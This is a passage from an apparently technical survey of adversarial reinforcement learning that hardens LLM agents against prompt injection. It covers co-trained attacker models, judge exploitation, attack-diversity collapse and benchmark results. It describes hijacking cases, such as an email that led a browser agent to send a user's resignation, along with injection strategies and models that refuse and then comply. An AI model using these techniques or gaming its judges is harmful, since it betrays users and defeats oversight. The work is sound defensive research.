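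To check whether training exploited Jev's mistakes, the researchers used a second judge, Qwen3Guard, to find harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. With the probability reward, these responses fell as a share of all responses to harmful prompts in all 11 runs, in one case from 1.5% to 0.5%. With the binarized reward, the share rose in both runs, from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. The two binarized-reward models still did better on HarmBench than the original model, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the problem. The percentages themselves are probably too high, because when people reviewed responses from two probability-reward runs that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had passed, they considered only 13% harmful. Nobody did the same review for the binarized-reward runs.

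The choice of judge also affects what the model learns. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, the model increasingly opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. An agent could similarly learn to declare that it will ignore the comment and then add the turnips anyway. CoDeL instructs its judges to grade what a step does and disregard what it says, and a program that checks the shopping list can't be fooled this way.

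A stronger judge may not find what a weaker one misses. Reviewers confirmed ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently judged safe. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one. The two human reviewers often disagreed, and they never both called any of the ten harmful, so these may be borderline cases. Sending only Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini did not help much either. On Llama, it increased refusals of harmless requests without clearly improving safety, and it could not catch Jev's confident mistakes because Jev never forwarded them.

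In injection training, the attacker can also exploit the judge, because the judge reads text that the attacker wrote. An attacker rewarded by a judge may learn to write injections that convince the judge that a well-behaved agent was hijacked. The defender is then penalized for good behavior, and the attacker stops looking for real weaknesses. Showing the judge only the user's request and the agent's tool calls would remove most of the attacker's influence on it, but the judge might then be unable to tell whose instruction the agent was following. CoDeL's safety judge sees an excerpt of the injection for this reason. An attacker can't persuade a program check, but it can still exploit a badly written one, for instance by choosing a goal that the agent meets during its normal task.

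A developer should therefore use programs wherever the harm leaves a trace that code can check, and use judges for the rest. Lee and colleagues recommend testing a judge against human labels before training, using two other judges to track its confident misses during training, and having people review a sample at the end. They also recommend repeating the offline tests whenever the judge's supplier releases a new version. For Jev, rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 cents.

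## Training an attacker alongside the agent

A developer can train the agent on a fixed set of injections, have a model with frozen weights write new ones, or train an attacking model at the same time as the agent. The min-max formula requires the strongest injection against the current agent, and only the third option continues the search for it as the agent changes.

### Fixed attacks, frozen attackers and learning attackers

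An agent overfits to a fixed set of attacks because it can score well without learning the general rule. Suppose a developer has 200 comments asking for turnips, and all of them openly address AI assistants. The agent can bring its ASR on the set to zero by ignoring any sentence addressed to an AI assistant. Every rollout then earns the same reward, so training no longer changes the agent, even though a comment written as a correction to the recipe will still work.

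*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how little training on fixed attack templates carries over to an adaptive attacker, a trained model that sees how the agent reacted to one injection before it writes the next. Training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on fixed templates with GRPO cut its ASR on templates from 13.1% to 6.2%, but only from 41.3% to 39.8% against the adaptive attacker. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a critic instead of comparing rollouts within a group, did better, with an ASR of 5.0% on templates and 31.0% against the adaptive attacker.

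A frozen attacker writes a new injection for every episode, so the agent can't memorize the texts, but the attacker's way of writing them never changes. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B against such an attacker and against one that kept learning. On Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many kinds of unsafe behavior by agents, the ASR was 49.1% for the original model, 31.0% after training against the frozen attacker and 22.9% after training against the learning one. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments on direct prompt injection, defenders also improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker kept learning, even compared with training against a frozen attacker that could test its attacks on the defender.

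The attacker and the agent can be trained at different times. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repeated cycle of finding attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser and retraining the agent against them. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning sends a draft injection to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the agent would produce on reading it. The attacker revises the draft several times before submitting it. One attack was an email placed in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. It gave no success rates from before or after the update, so the update's effect is unknown. OpenAI considers prompt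 injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of alternation inefficient and possibly unstable. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, their work on chat models at Meta, they update the attacker and defender together, so that each always trains against the other's current version.

### The GPT-Red loop

OpenAI's GPT-Red also trains together with its defenders. Its loop has seven steps, which the recipe page can illustrate.

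The loop first samples an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of several defenders. It then picks a place for the injection, such as the comment under the recipe, and a goal, such as adding turnips to the list. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the page.

In the third step, the attacker writes an injection to a file and passes the file to a tool, which inserts the text at the injection point and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, often with the probabilities of the tokens it produced and sometimes with feedback from judge models. The attacker can edit the file and try again, or write code that tests many variants at once. When it decides to stop or runs out of time, it submits a final version, and the loop discards the trial runs. In a test on direct injections with an untrained attacker,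 Wallace and colleagues found that this sequential search succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, especially when the number was large.

Fourth, programs and language models check that the injection is valid. They may require it to match the format of the tool's output or to stay below a certain length. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0. Fifth, the loop inserts a valid injection and resumes the defender from that point. Sixth, the attacker earns a reward if the defender did what the injection asked, and the defender earns one for ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task. Finally, reinforcement learning updates both models.

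OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and turned tasks from its ordinary training into attack environments covering web browsing, email and calendars, function calls, coding, and images. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues say this makes it the largest safety training run published so far.

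The attacker is trained against a group of defenders to prevent mode collapse. In early runs with a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the group includes models robust to different attacks, the attacker does better by probing each one for its own weakness. After training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, Wallace and colleagues replayed the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight, and the attacks didn't always work. This result is consistent with an attacker that tailors its injections, but it is indirect evidence that the group prevents collapse, since they give no figures for the collapse with a single defender.

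The trained attacker also works outside its training environments. In scenarios from a 2025 public red-teaming competition, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 more often than the human contestants had. After practicing in a simulation, it got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

### How GPT-5.6 did against these attacks

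OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. It had trained models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. To test whether the resistance extended to attacks and tasks not seen in training, Wallace and colleagues ranked attacks by average success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task, and all of agentic coding. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks.

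The results on the competition scenarios were better. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attacks on GPT-5.6, the lowest rate for any OpenAI model in the comparison, and none of the human contestants' attacks worked. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

OpenAI evaluated its own system with its own attacker. GPT-5.6 also differs from the older models in many ways besides its training on GPT-Red's attacks, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of that training. The 4% figure is an average over attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying would succeed more often.

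Zhang and colleagues at South China University of Technology provided a partial outside check by running their adaptive attacker against GPT-5.4, which had been trained on attacks from an early version of GPT-Red. The attacker succeeded in 10 of 1,187 cases (0.84%). But it had learned its attacks on Qwen3.5-9B and had never practiced on GPT-5.4, whereas GPT-Red found working attacks against every GPT-5 model up to GPT-5.5. The outside result supports the claim that these models resist attacks made for other models, but it gives little information about their worst case.

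### Three research systems

Researchers have tested co-training in more detail on small open models. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ARLAS, which trains web agents not to leak their users' data. At each step, the attacker adds an injection at a random line of the page. If the agent leaks any of the invented personal details in its prompt, the attacker gets +1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent finishes its task, it gets +1 and the attacker gets −1. If the agent fails or runs out of steps, both get −1. This last outcome is an exception to what the paper calls a zero-sum game, and it is useful because the attacker gains nothing by merely confusing the agent.

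The ARLAS agent trains against attackers drawn at random from all earlier checkpoints, while the attacker trains only against the latest agent. On unseen tasks from BrowserGym, the collection of web tasks used in training, the agent did better against every attacker tested than agents trained by other methods. The gains on AgentDojo were small, with the attack success rate falling from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma 3 12B and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen3 14B. An older self-play method also reached 5.4% on Gemma, while an agent trained only to complete tasks, without an attacker, ended at 8.0%.

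CoER lets the attacker inject several times in one episode and trains in three stages. First, the attacker learns to imitate 3,995 episodes in which stronger models hijacked the untrained agent. Both models are then trained with PPO. Of the attacked episodes, 40% pair the current attacker with the current agent, 25% pair a past attacker with the current agent, 25% pair the current attacker with a past agent, and 10% use fixed templates. The agent's reward is 1 for finishing the user's task safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 for any hijack. The PPO stage ran on 56 GPUs, 40 of which only generated episodes.

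In the third stage, saved attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent then imitates 5,760 of these models' episodes, all of which programs had confirmed as safe and complete. The table shows how the agent did against the adaptive attacker after different kinds of training. "Safe completion" is the share of attacked episodes in which the agent finished the user's task without being hijacked.

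| Training | ASR | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed templates (PPO) | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training, current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training, current and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation (CoER) | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Co-training alone improved on the templates by only five percentage points, and imitation achieved most of the reduction. Zhang and colleagues separated the two contributions by training four agents, starting from either the original or the co-trained agent and collecting demonstrations under either fixed attacks or the saved attackers. The original agent had an attack success rate of 15.0% after imitating demonstrations collected under fixed attacks, and 6.0% after imitating those collected under the saved attackers. For the co-trained agent, the figures were 9.0% and 0.25%. Much of the value of co-training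 therefore came from attackers that made the demonstrations more instructive. But the attacker used for testing came from the same run as the saved attackers, so these figures are a poor guide to how the agent would do against unfamiliar attackers.

In AgentSafeEvo, the attacker writes a whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and what the tools return. This covers indirect injection, jailbreaks and several other attacks. A judge model gives the agent +1 or −1 for safety and the same for usefulness, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's average over several attempts. A task on which the agent always fails in the same way earns the attacker a high reward, but the agent learns nothing from it. Wang and colleagues therefore give each task a weight,

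$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_j|\sigma_j-\bar\sigma|},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the agent's rewards on task $i$, $\bar\sigma$ is the average of these across the tasks written from the same starting material, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. The method multiplies both models' advantages by this weight.

For example, suppose four tasks hijack the agent in none, one, four and all of eight attempts, and the agent scores 2 for completing the user's task safely and 0 for completing it but also obeying the attacker. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.64, 1.21, 1.50 and 0.64. The attacker's advantage falls from 1.53 to 0.98 for the task that always works and rises from 0.24 to 0.36 for the task that works half the time, so the gap narrows, though the first is still larger.

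The next table compares the weighted version with simpler ones. MCP Security Bench tests attacks delivered through tool descriptions, parameters and responses, and ToolHop tests ordinary tasks that need several tools in a row.

| Training | ASR, Agent-SafetyBench | ASR, MCP Security Bench | Accuracy, ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 60.4% | 21.8% |
| Frozen attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% | 39.4% |
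| Co-training, equal weights | 22.9% | 32.9% | 40.1% |
| Co-training, only the attacker's updates weighted | 14.1% | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| Co-training, only the agent's updates weighted | 15.5% | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| Co-training, both weighted | 17.8% | 31.3% | 48.0% |

Weighting both models' updates produced the most capable agent, while weighting only the attacker's produced the safest one on both safety benchmarks. A developer who cares mainly about ASR might prefer the second version. Co-training seems to have mattered less for prompt injection. On AgentDojo, training against the frozen attacker lowered the ASR from 22.2% to 6.7%. The full method lowered it to 6.2%, but that further drop is no larger than the variation between runs. Utility under attack did rise, from 61.4% to 66.5%.

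AgentDojo is the one benchmark that all three systems share.

| | ARLAS | CoER | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent model | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B |
| Agent trains against | All past attackers | Current and past attackers, templates | Current attacker |
| Attacker trains against | Latest agent | Current and past agents | Current agent |
| ASR, before and after | 6.3%, 5.4% | 13.3%, 2.2% | 22.2%, 6.2% |
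| Utility under attack, before and after | 24.4%, 25.8% | 84.6%, 86.3% | 53.6%, 66.5% |

These results are not a ranking of the methods, because the models started from very different levels and CoER trained in some of the benchmark's own environments, while ARLAS trained only on web pages. Gemma's low ASR is probably due partly to its low utility, since it completes only a quarter of its tasks.

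### How co-training goes wrong

**Cycling.** An agent that has learned to resist blunt commands may lose some of that resistance while it trains on comments disguised as recipe corrections. The attacker then returns to blunt commands, and the cycle repeats. The training ASR rises and falls during cycling, but also during healthy training. Wallace and colleagues saw it dip whenever their defender learned to resist one strategy, before the attacker found another. To distinguish the two cases, a developer can save checkpoints of both models and run every attacker against every agent. In a healthy run, later agents do better against old attackers as well as new ones, whereas in a cycling run the latest agent does worse than an earlier one against some old attacker.

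ARLAS and CoER both address this by reusing past attackers in training. The benefit was modest. The ARLAS agent's attack success rate on AgentDojo was 5.4% with past attackers and 6.6% without them. Paulus and colleagues reduce instability by generating the training conversations with a moving average of each model's recent weights, which changes more slowly than the latest weights.

**Forgetting.** Either model can also lose an old skill without any cycle. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it got better against the defender it trained on and worse against others. Training against several defenders, or against past ones, counters this. In CoER, training the attacker against past agents as well raised its success rate against the original agent from 57.4% to 63.1%, counting only episodes that reached an injection. Also training the agent against past attackers, while keeping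 the total share of past opponents the same, raised the rate to 65.7%. Each version was trained only once, so the difference between 63.1% and 65.7% may be noise.

A developer can test whether the finished agent has forgotten how to resist earlier attacks by running saved attackers against it again. Zhang and colleagues gave four saved attackers two attempts each at every case. The attack success rate against CoER rose from 0.25% on the first attempt to 5.0% over all eight, compared with 15.0% for the co-trained agent that had imitated demonstrations collected under fixed attacks.

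If the attacker is too weak, it has no successes to learn from, and if it is too strong, the agent has none. With GRPO, both problems increase the share of groups in which all rewards are equal, and these groups provide no learning signal. ARLAS drops them from the update, which saves computation but doesn't create a signal. To prevent the problem at the start of reinforcement learning, ARLAS first trains both models to imitate successful episodes from larger models. It also leaves out web tasks that a larger model solves less than 20% of the time. In CoER, imitation raised the attacker's success rate against the original agent from 38.8% to 49.6% before reinforcement learning began. AgentSafeEvo addresses attackers that are too strong by giving more weight to tasks the agent sometimes gets right.

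**Invalid attacks.** An attacker may find it easier to exploit the training rules than to hijack the agent. Paulus and colleagues note that if the attacker's reward is simply the negative of the defender's, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker for causing a specific mistake, either a harmful answer to a harmful request or a needless deflection of a harmless one. Another judge checks that the attack keeps the meaning of the original request, and attacks that fail this check never rank above those that pass.

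Attackers also exploit badly written checks. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a system prompt banned unusual symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. People find such attacks only by reading a sample of the successful ones. GPT-Red checks whether attacks are valid and gives invalid ones zero reward, which discourages attacks that a real attacker couldn't carry out. CoER deletes malformed injections and gives a failed attack a bonus of 0.05 only if every injection in the episode was well formed. The bonus teaches the attacker the format, but it doesn't indicate which failed attack came closest to working.

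Some methods train a single model as both attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues advise against this because updates for one role interfere with the other. The model may start refusing to write attacks in its attacker role, and a model that can write them on request is unsafe to deploy as a defender.

### A stronger agent or a stuck attacker

Even if none of this happens, a learned attacker only approximates the inner maximum, because it may never have tried the strongest injections. Its success rate is a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and can fall while the worst case stays the same.

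Let $p(\theta,\phi)$ be the ASR of an attacker with weights $\phi$ against an agent with weights $\theta$. If training changes these to $\phi'$ and $\theta'$, the change in the training ASR is

$$p(\theta',\phi')-p(\theta,\phi)=\big[p(\theta',\phi')-p(\theta,\phi')\big]+\big[p(\theta,\phi')-p(\theta,\phi)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the agent while the attacker stays fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the attacker against the original agent. AgentSafeEvo (Wang et al.) measured all the necessary values on 100 held-out starting points. The initial attacker succeeded 55.8% of the time against the original agent. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original agent and 49.8% against the final one. Changing the attacker therefore raised the success rate against the original agent by 37 points, and changing the agent lowered the final attacker's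 success rate by 43 points. Comparing only the matched pairs would show just a six-point fall. With ARLAS, the ASR of matched pairs rose during training, although the agent was improving against every fixed attacker.

The second bracket requires a reference defender, which is a frozen old copy of the agent. If the attacker's ASR against it falls, the attacker has become weaker, and a low training ASR is not evidence that the current agent is robust. But a high ASR against the reference doesn't prove that the attacker is still improving, because it may be good at exploiting old weaknesses but unable to attack the current agent successfully.

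To check for this, the developer freezes the finished agent and trains a fresh attacker against it, starting from weights that were not used in co-training. The developer should also train a second fresh attacker in the same way against the reference defender, to confirm that the method can produce a competent attacker. If only the second attacker succeeds, the agent has become stronger, at least against attackers of that kind and budget. If both succeed, the attacker from co-training was stuck.

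CoER shows why the attacker has to be fresh. Zhang and colleagues froze the finished agent and kept training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate rose from 0.36% to a peak of 0.59% (seven successes), then fell back. But this attacker came from the co-training run. It also had almost no successes to learn from, so its success rate would have stayed low whether or not stronger attacks existed.

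They also tested the agent on AgentLAB, a benchmark with attack goals that it had not trained on, where GPT-5.4 wrote the injections and could revise each one once. The ASR was 37.4% for the original agent, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% for the finished agent. The imitation stage, which had stopped nearly all attacks by the familiar attacker, made little difference against an unfamiliar one. The two tests use different tasks and goals, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but 14.1% is far too high to consider the agent secure just because known attackers rarely succeed. GPT-5.6's ASR of under 4% on the competition scenarios was also measured with the attacker that supplied its training attacks, so it could be higher against an unfamiliar attacker.

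A fresh attacker requires another training run, so a developer may be able to train one only before a release. The reference defender requires no training, and the developer can run it against every saved attacker.

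## Keeping the attacks diverse

During co-training, an attacker's success rate can stay high while its attacks become more alike. The agent then practices mostly against one kind of injection. If every comment in training is disguised as a correction to the recipe, for example, the attacker's success rate can fall close to zero even though the agent would still obey a comment disguised as a notice from the shopping-list service.

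### Wording, meaning and strategy

Attacks can differ in wording, meaning or strategy. Measures of wording, such as BLEU, count the short runs of words that two texts share. To compare meanings, a developer turns each text into a vector with an embedding model and measures the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the vectors. The strategy is the way an injection gets the agent to leave the user's task, for example with a false message that the task is already finished.

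Two comments that falsely correct a recipe to add turnips, one in formal prose and one in slang, differ mainly in wording. A false correction that asks for turnips and one that asks for a payment differ in meaning but use the same strategy. Strategy probably matters most to the defender, since an agent that has learned to ignore false corrections should also ignore reworded ones. It is also harder to measure than wording or meaning, because someone has to judge how each text works.

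### Attackers that narrow as they improve

Most measurements of narrowing come from jailbreaks of chat models without tools. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train attackers and defenders together, a method they call AdvGRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, they lowered the ASR against Qwen2.5-7B from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest. On DAN, a set of human-written "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%.

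Their attacker had come to frame its requests in only a few ways, and they suggest this may be why the defender did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. This is plausible but untested, because they did not train a second defender against a more varied attacker. Paulus and colleagues' method reached 10.3% on DAN with the same defender model, but it also used a different training algorithm.

Tava (2026) reproduced and measured the narrowing in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini. In each training job, the attacker wrote 16 jailbreaks for each of 96 harmful requests and earned a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight jailbreaks for each of 26 other requests, which Tava used only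 for measurement.

For each request $b$, let $d_b(u)$ be the mean cosine distance between all pairs of valid attacks after $u$ updates. The attack diversity retention is

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

where the sums cover the requests with at least two valid attacks both before and after training (25 of the 26). A value of 1 means that the trained attacker's jailbreaks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's. In the second run, for example, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, which gives an ADR of 0.60.

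The table shows the results of the final check, for which the attackers wrote new jailbreaks. Tava measured success on the first attempt against the original defender. The last row gives the share of successful training attacks at the last update that belonged to the most common of seven strategy families.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 95% interval for ADR | 0.57–0.70 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.57–0.70 |
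| ADR among attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, before and after | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Share of the most common family | 79% | 63% | 32% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their spread while becoming far more successful, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the loss. The ADR first rose in two of the runs, to 1.41 and 1.66, and stayed above 0.75 in all three until at least the tenth update, so a short run might not have shown the loss either.

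Part of the decline is due to the attacks getting longer. The jailbreaks in the first and third runs roughly doubled in length during training, and longer texts tend to lie closer together in the embedding space. Comparing attacks of similar length raises the ADR by 0.07 to 0.09. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing intermediate results, which makes the intervals somewhat too optimistic.

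The last row shows why ADR can't replace a measure of strategy. The first and third runs have the same ADR, but in the first run 79% of the successful attacks framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical, while in the third they were spread over four families. The family labels are rough because a program assigned each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions and nobody checked the results by hand.

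### Where the narrowing comes from

The attacks might become less diverse because the defender learns to refuse some kinds, leaving fewer that work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by repeating the experiment with a frozen defender. Another run kept the co-training but halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Co-trained defender | Frozen defender | Co-trained defender, half learning rate |
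|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeed, iterations 12 and 24 | 50%, 84% | 61%, 67% | 16%, 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against the frozen defender, so narrowing does not require a defender that adapts. By iteration 24 the first two runs had nearly the same ADR. Co-training therefore seems to delay narrowing without preventing it, perhaps because the defender learns to refuse the attacker's most common pattern, which forces the attacker to try others for a while.

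The size of the delay is uncertain because each setting had only one run. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, before the first defender update, but their ADRs already differed by 0.16. The figure of 0.891 was also unusually high, as the first study's three runs had values of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same point.

Tava suspects that the attacks become less diverse because the reward depends only on success. At each of the 72 attacker updates in the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were closer together than the valid attacks as a whole. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbor in the previous iteration had succeeded, even against the frozen defender. In the last four iterations, more than 80% of the co-trained attacker's training jailbreaks began with the same four words.

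A modest advantage could have this effect. Suppose an attacker uses two patterns equally often, one succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the other, and each update multiplies a pattern's probability by $e^{p}$, where $p$ is its success rate. After 24 updates, the ratio between the two patterns is $e^{0.1\times 24}\approx 11$, and the stronger one makes up 92% of the attacks. The step size is arbitrary, but the ratio grows exponentially at any step size, and no term in the reward counteracts this growth.

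This explanation is still a hypothesis, because Tava did not change the reward to test whether diversity would recover. The successful patterns could also have done better because of the classifier that judged success. If the classifier tends to count fictional answers as harmful, the attacker may have adapted to it as well as to the defender.

In the same study, the share of three-word sequences that differed between attacks on the same request stayed within 4% of its initial value in every run, while the embedding distances fell by up to half. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have missed this loss of diversity.

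### Rewarding attacks for being different

The obvious way to keep attacks diverse is to add a diversity term to the attacker's reward. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on injections in tool outputs. The attacker, RL-Hammer, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO on goals from InjecAgent. When rewarded only for success, it tended to settle on one universal pattern, which a person could copy and use without the model.

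The researchers then added rewards based on four measures of similarity, including one judged by GPT-4o-mini. In the table, lower similarity means more varied attacks.

| Diversity reward | BLEU similarity | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to the judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding distance | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
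| Judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding distance | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Each reward greatly improved the measure it used, with almost no reduction in ASR. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found that many still used the same strategy. The attacker trained on BLEU changed capital letters and swapped words. The one trained on embedding distance put an unrelated question before each injection, which changed the embedding but not how the attack worked. The judge's scores were no more reliable, since training on them brought the judged similarity to zero but left the embedding similarity unchanged.

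Researchers have also tried to keep the attacker's word choice unpredictable by rewarding the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an entropy bonus that adapts during training. It slightly improved diversity but was hard to tune. Another method stabilized the entropy but left the dominant strategy unchanged. This is unsurprising, because an attacker can choose among many words at every position and still tell the same story.

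A third option is to train several attackers and let each stay narrow. Wen and colleagues found that attackers trained from different random seeds could settle on different strategies, and Tava's three runs also ended with different mixes. Pooling their attacks would require no measure of diversity, but it multiplies the training compute, and two attackers could still find the same pattern. GPT-Red applies the same idea to defenders, giving one attacker several targets with different weaknesses.

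### Sampling in proportion to success

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attacks with the highest reward, whereas a generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time should therefore appear four-fifths as often as one that succeeds 50% of the time. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning* (2025) applies this idea to jailbreaks. He and colleagues cite it as evidence that varied training attacks improve robustness to new ones.

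The KL penalty in GRPO offers a weaker protection of the same kind. If training maximizes the success rate $p(y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, the best possible attacker is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y)/\beta}.$$

Every attack keeps some probability, but the amount depends on β. With Tava's value of 0.005, if one attack succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. With β = 0.04, the factor is about 12. GRPO's division by the standard deviation favors the more successful attacks even further, though an actual run stops long before it reaches this optimum. A larger β would preserve more variety, but it also makes the attacker weaker. Wen and colleagues found that even β = 0.01 made their attacker noticeably less successful, so they removed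 the penalty.

Sampling texts in proportion to reward still favors strategies that work in many wordings. If a false correction works in 1,000 wordings and a false notice in ten, and all succeed equally often, a perfectly trained GFlowNet will write 100 corrections for every notice. The developer can make the reward depend on the strategy as well, but then needs a way to recognize strategies. A GFlowNet also learns little from attacks that earn zero reward, so it doesn't solve the problem of an agent that resists nearly every attack.

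### More successes, weaker defenders

PIPETTE, by He and colleagues, is the closest test of these ideas on tool-using agents. They first asked whether a more successful attacker produces a more robust agent. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith, another attacker trained with GRPO, on 560 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks from AgentDyn, and collected every injection that hijacked the original agent. They then trained the agent on each attacker's collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on the agent's own actions from episodes without injections.

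They tested the agent on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks it had not seen in training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers separating the parts of a conversation. The other two are adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per pair. TAP branches out from promising injections and discards weak ones, while the genetic search keeps a varied population of injections and mutates them. The last two columns give the highest ASR among the three attacks. The PIPETTE-Red rows refer to He and colleagues' own attacker.

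| Agent and attacker | Training pairs hijacked at least once | Injections collected | Highest ASR after reinforcement learning | Highest ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
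| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE-Red | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith hijacked more of the training pairs than RL-Hammer did, but agents trained on PISmith's attacks were less robust in three of the four comparisons. This evidence is limited because each of the 40 test pairs counts for 2.5 percentage points, and only the gap between 27.5% and 47.5% (11 pairs against 19) is large. Still, the table shows that training on a larger number of successful attacks does not guarantee a more robust agent.

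### A reward for new strategies

He and colleagues' explanation is that the extra successes repeated familiar strategies on new tasks. To test it, they needed to describe strategies automatically. A small language model reads each successful injection and explains, without mentioning the specific task, how the text draws the agent away from the user's request. An embedding model turns the explanations into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $X$. The method then looks for 32 reusable strategies, the columns of a dictionary $D$, by solving

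$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\mu\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1,$$

where no column of $D$ may be longer than 1. The matrix $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The first term penalizes explanations that the dictionary reproduces badly, and the second, weighted by $\mu$, keeps the number of strategies per explanation small. One of the strategies found this way pretends that the task is complete and then starts a new one. Another disguises the attacker's goal as an entry in the agent's own to-do list.

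For each new injection, the method finds the five strategies that best reproduce its explanation and shows them to a grading model, which rates from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the attack. This rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score (ES). A reworded version of a known attack should score close to 1 and a new strategy close to 0.

For successive points in training, He and colleagues built a dictionary from each attacker's successes up to then and checked how well it explained the unseen ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's scores stagnated or declined after the first 50 training steps. These results support the explanation, but nobody has compared the grader's ratings with human judgement.

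PIPETTE-Red turns the score into a reward for strategy coverage,

$$r_{\text{coverage}}=r_{\text{success}}\,(1-\mathrm{ES}).$$

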